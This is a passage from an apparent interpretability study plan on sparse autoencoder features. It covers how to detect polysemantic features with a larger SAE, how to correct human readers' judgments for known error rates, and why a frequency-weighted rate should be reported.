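Features from a larger SAE could suggest groups for the readers to check. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses them to break down a mixed feature in an SAE with about 4,000 features. For example, a question about Autobots activates the mixed feature. In an SAE with 131,000 features, the same question activates a feature for the Transformers franchise but none of the others that seem to make up the mixture. The match isn't exact, since many texts that activate the larger SAE's feature for "change"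 don't activate the mixed one. The larger SAE's features may also be polysemantic, so they can't replace the readers.

Readers will make mistakes, and the study can measure them by including cases with known answers. Passages pooled from two unrelated features show what share of mixtures the readers catch, *s*. Features with simple, thoroughly tested labels show what share of single concepts they wrongly split, *w*. The corrected rate is

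(observed rate − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Suppose the readers find several concepts in 120 of the 400 high-scoring features, or 30% (95% interval 26–35%). If they catch 80% of known mixtures and wrongly split 10% of single concepts, the corrected rate is 29%, with an interval of about 22–35% before allowing for uncertainty in the 80% and 10% estimates. If the observed rate were 10%, the corrected rate would be zero, because the readers' mistakes alone could produce it.

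The study should also report a second rate that weights each feature by how often it activates. The unweighted rate describes a label picked at random from the collection, but people who look up the features active on a passage see the labels of frequent features more often. A few frequent features with hidden triggers could make the weighted rate much higher.
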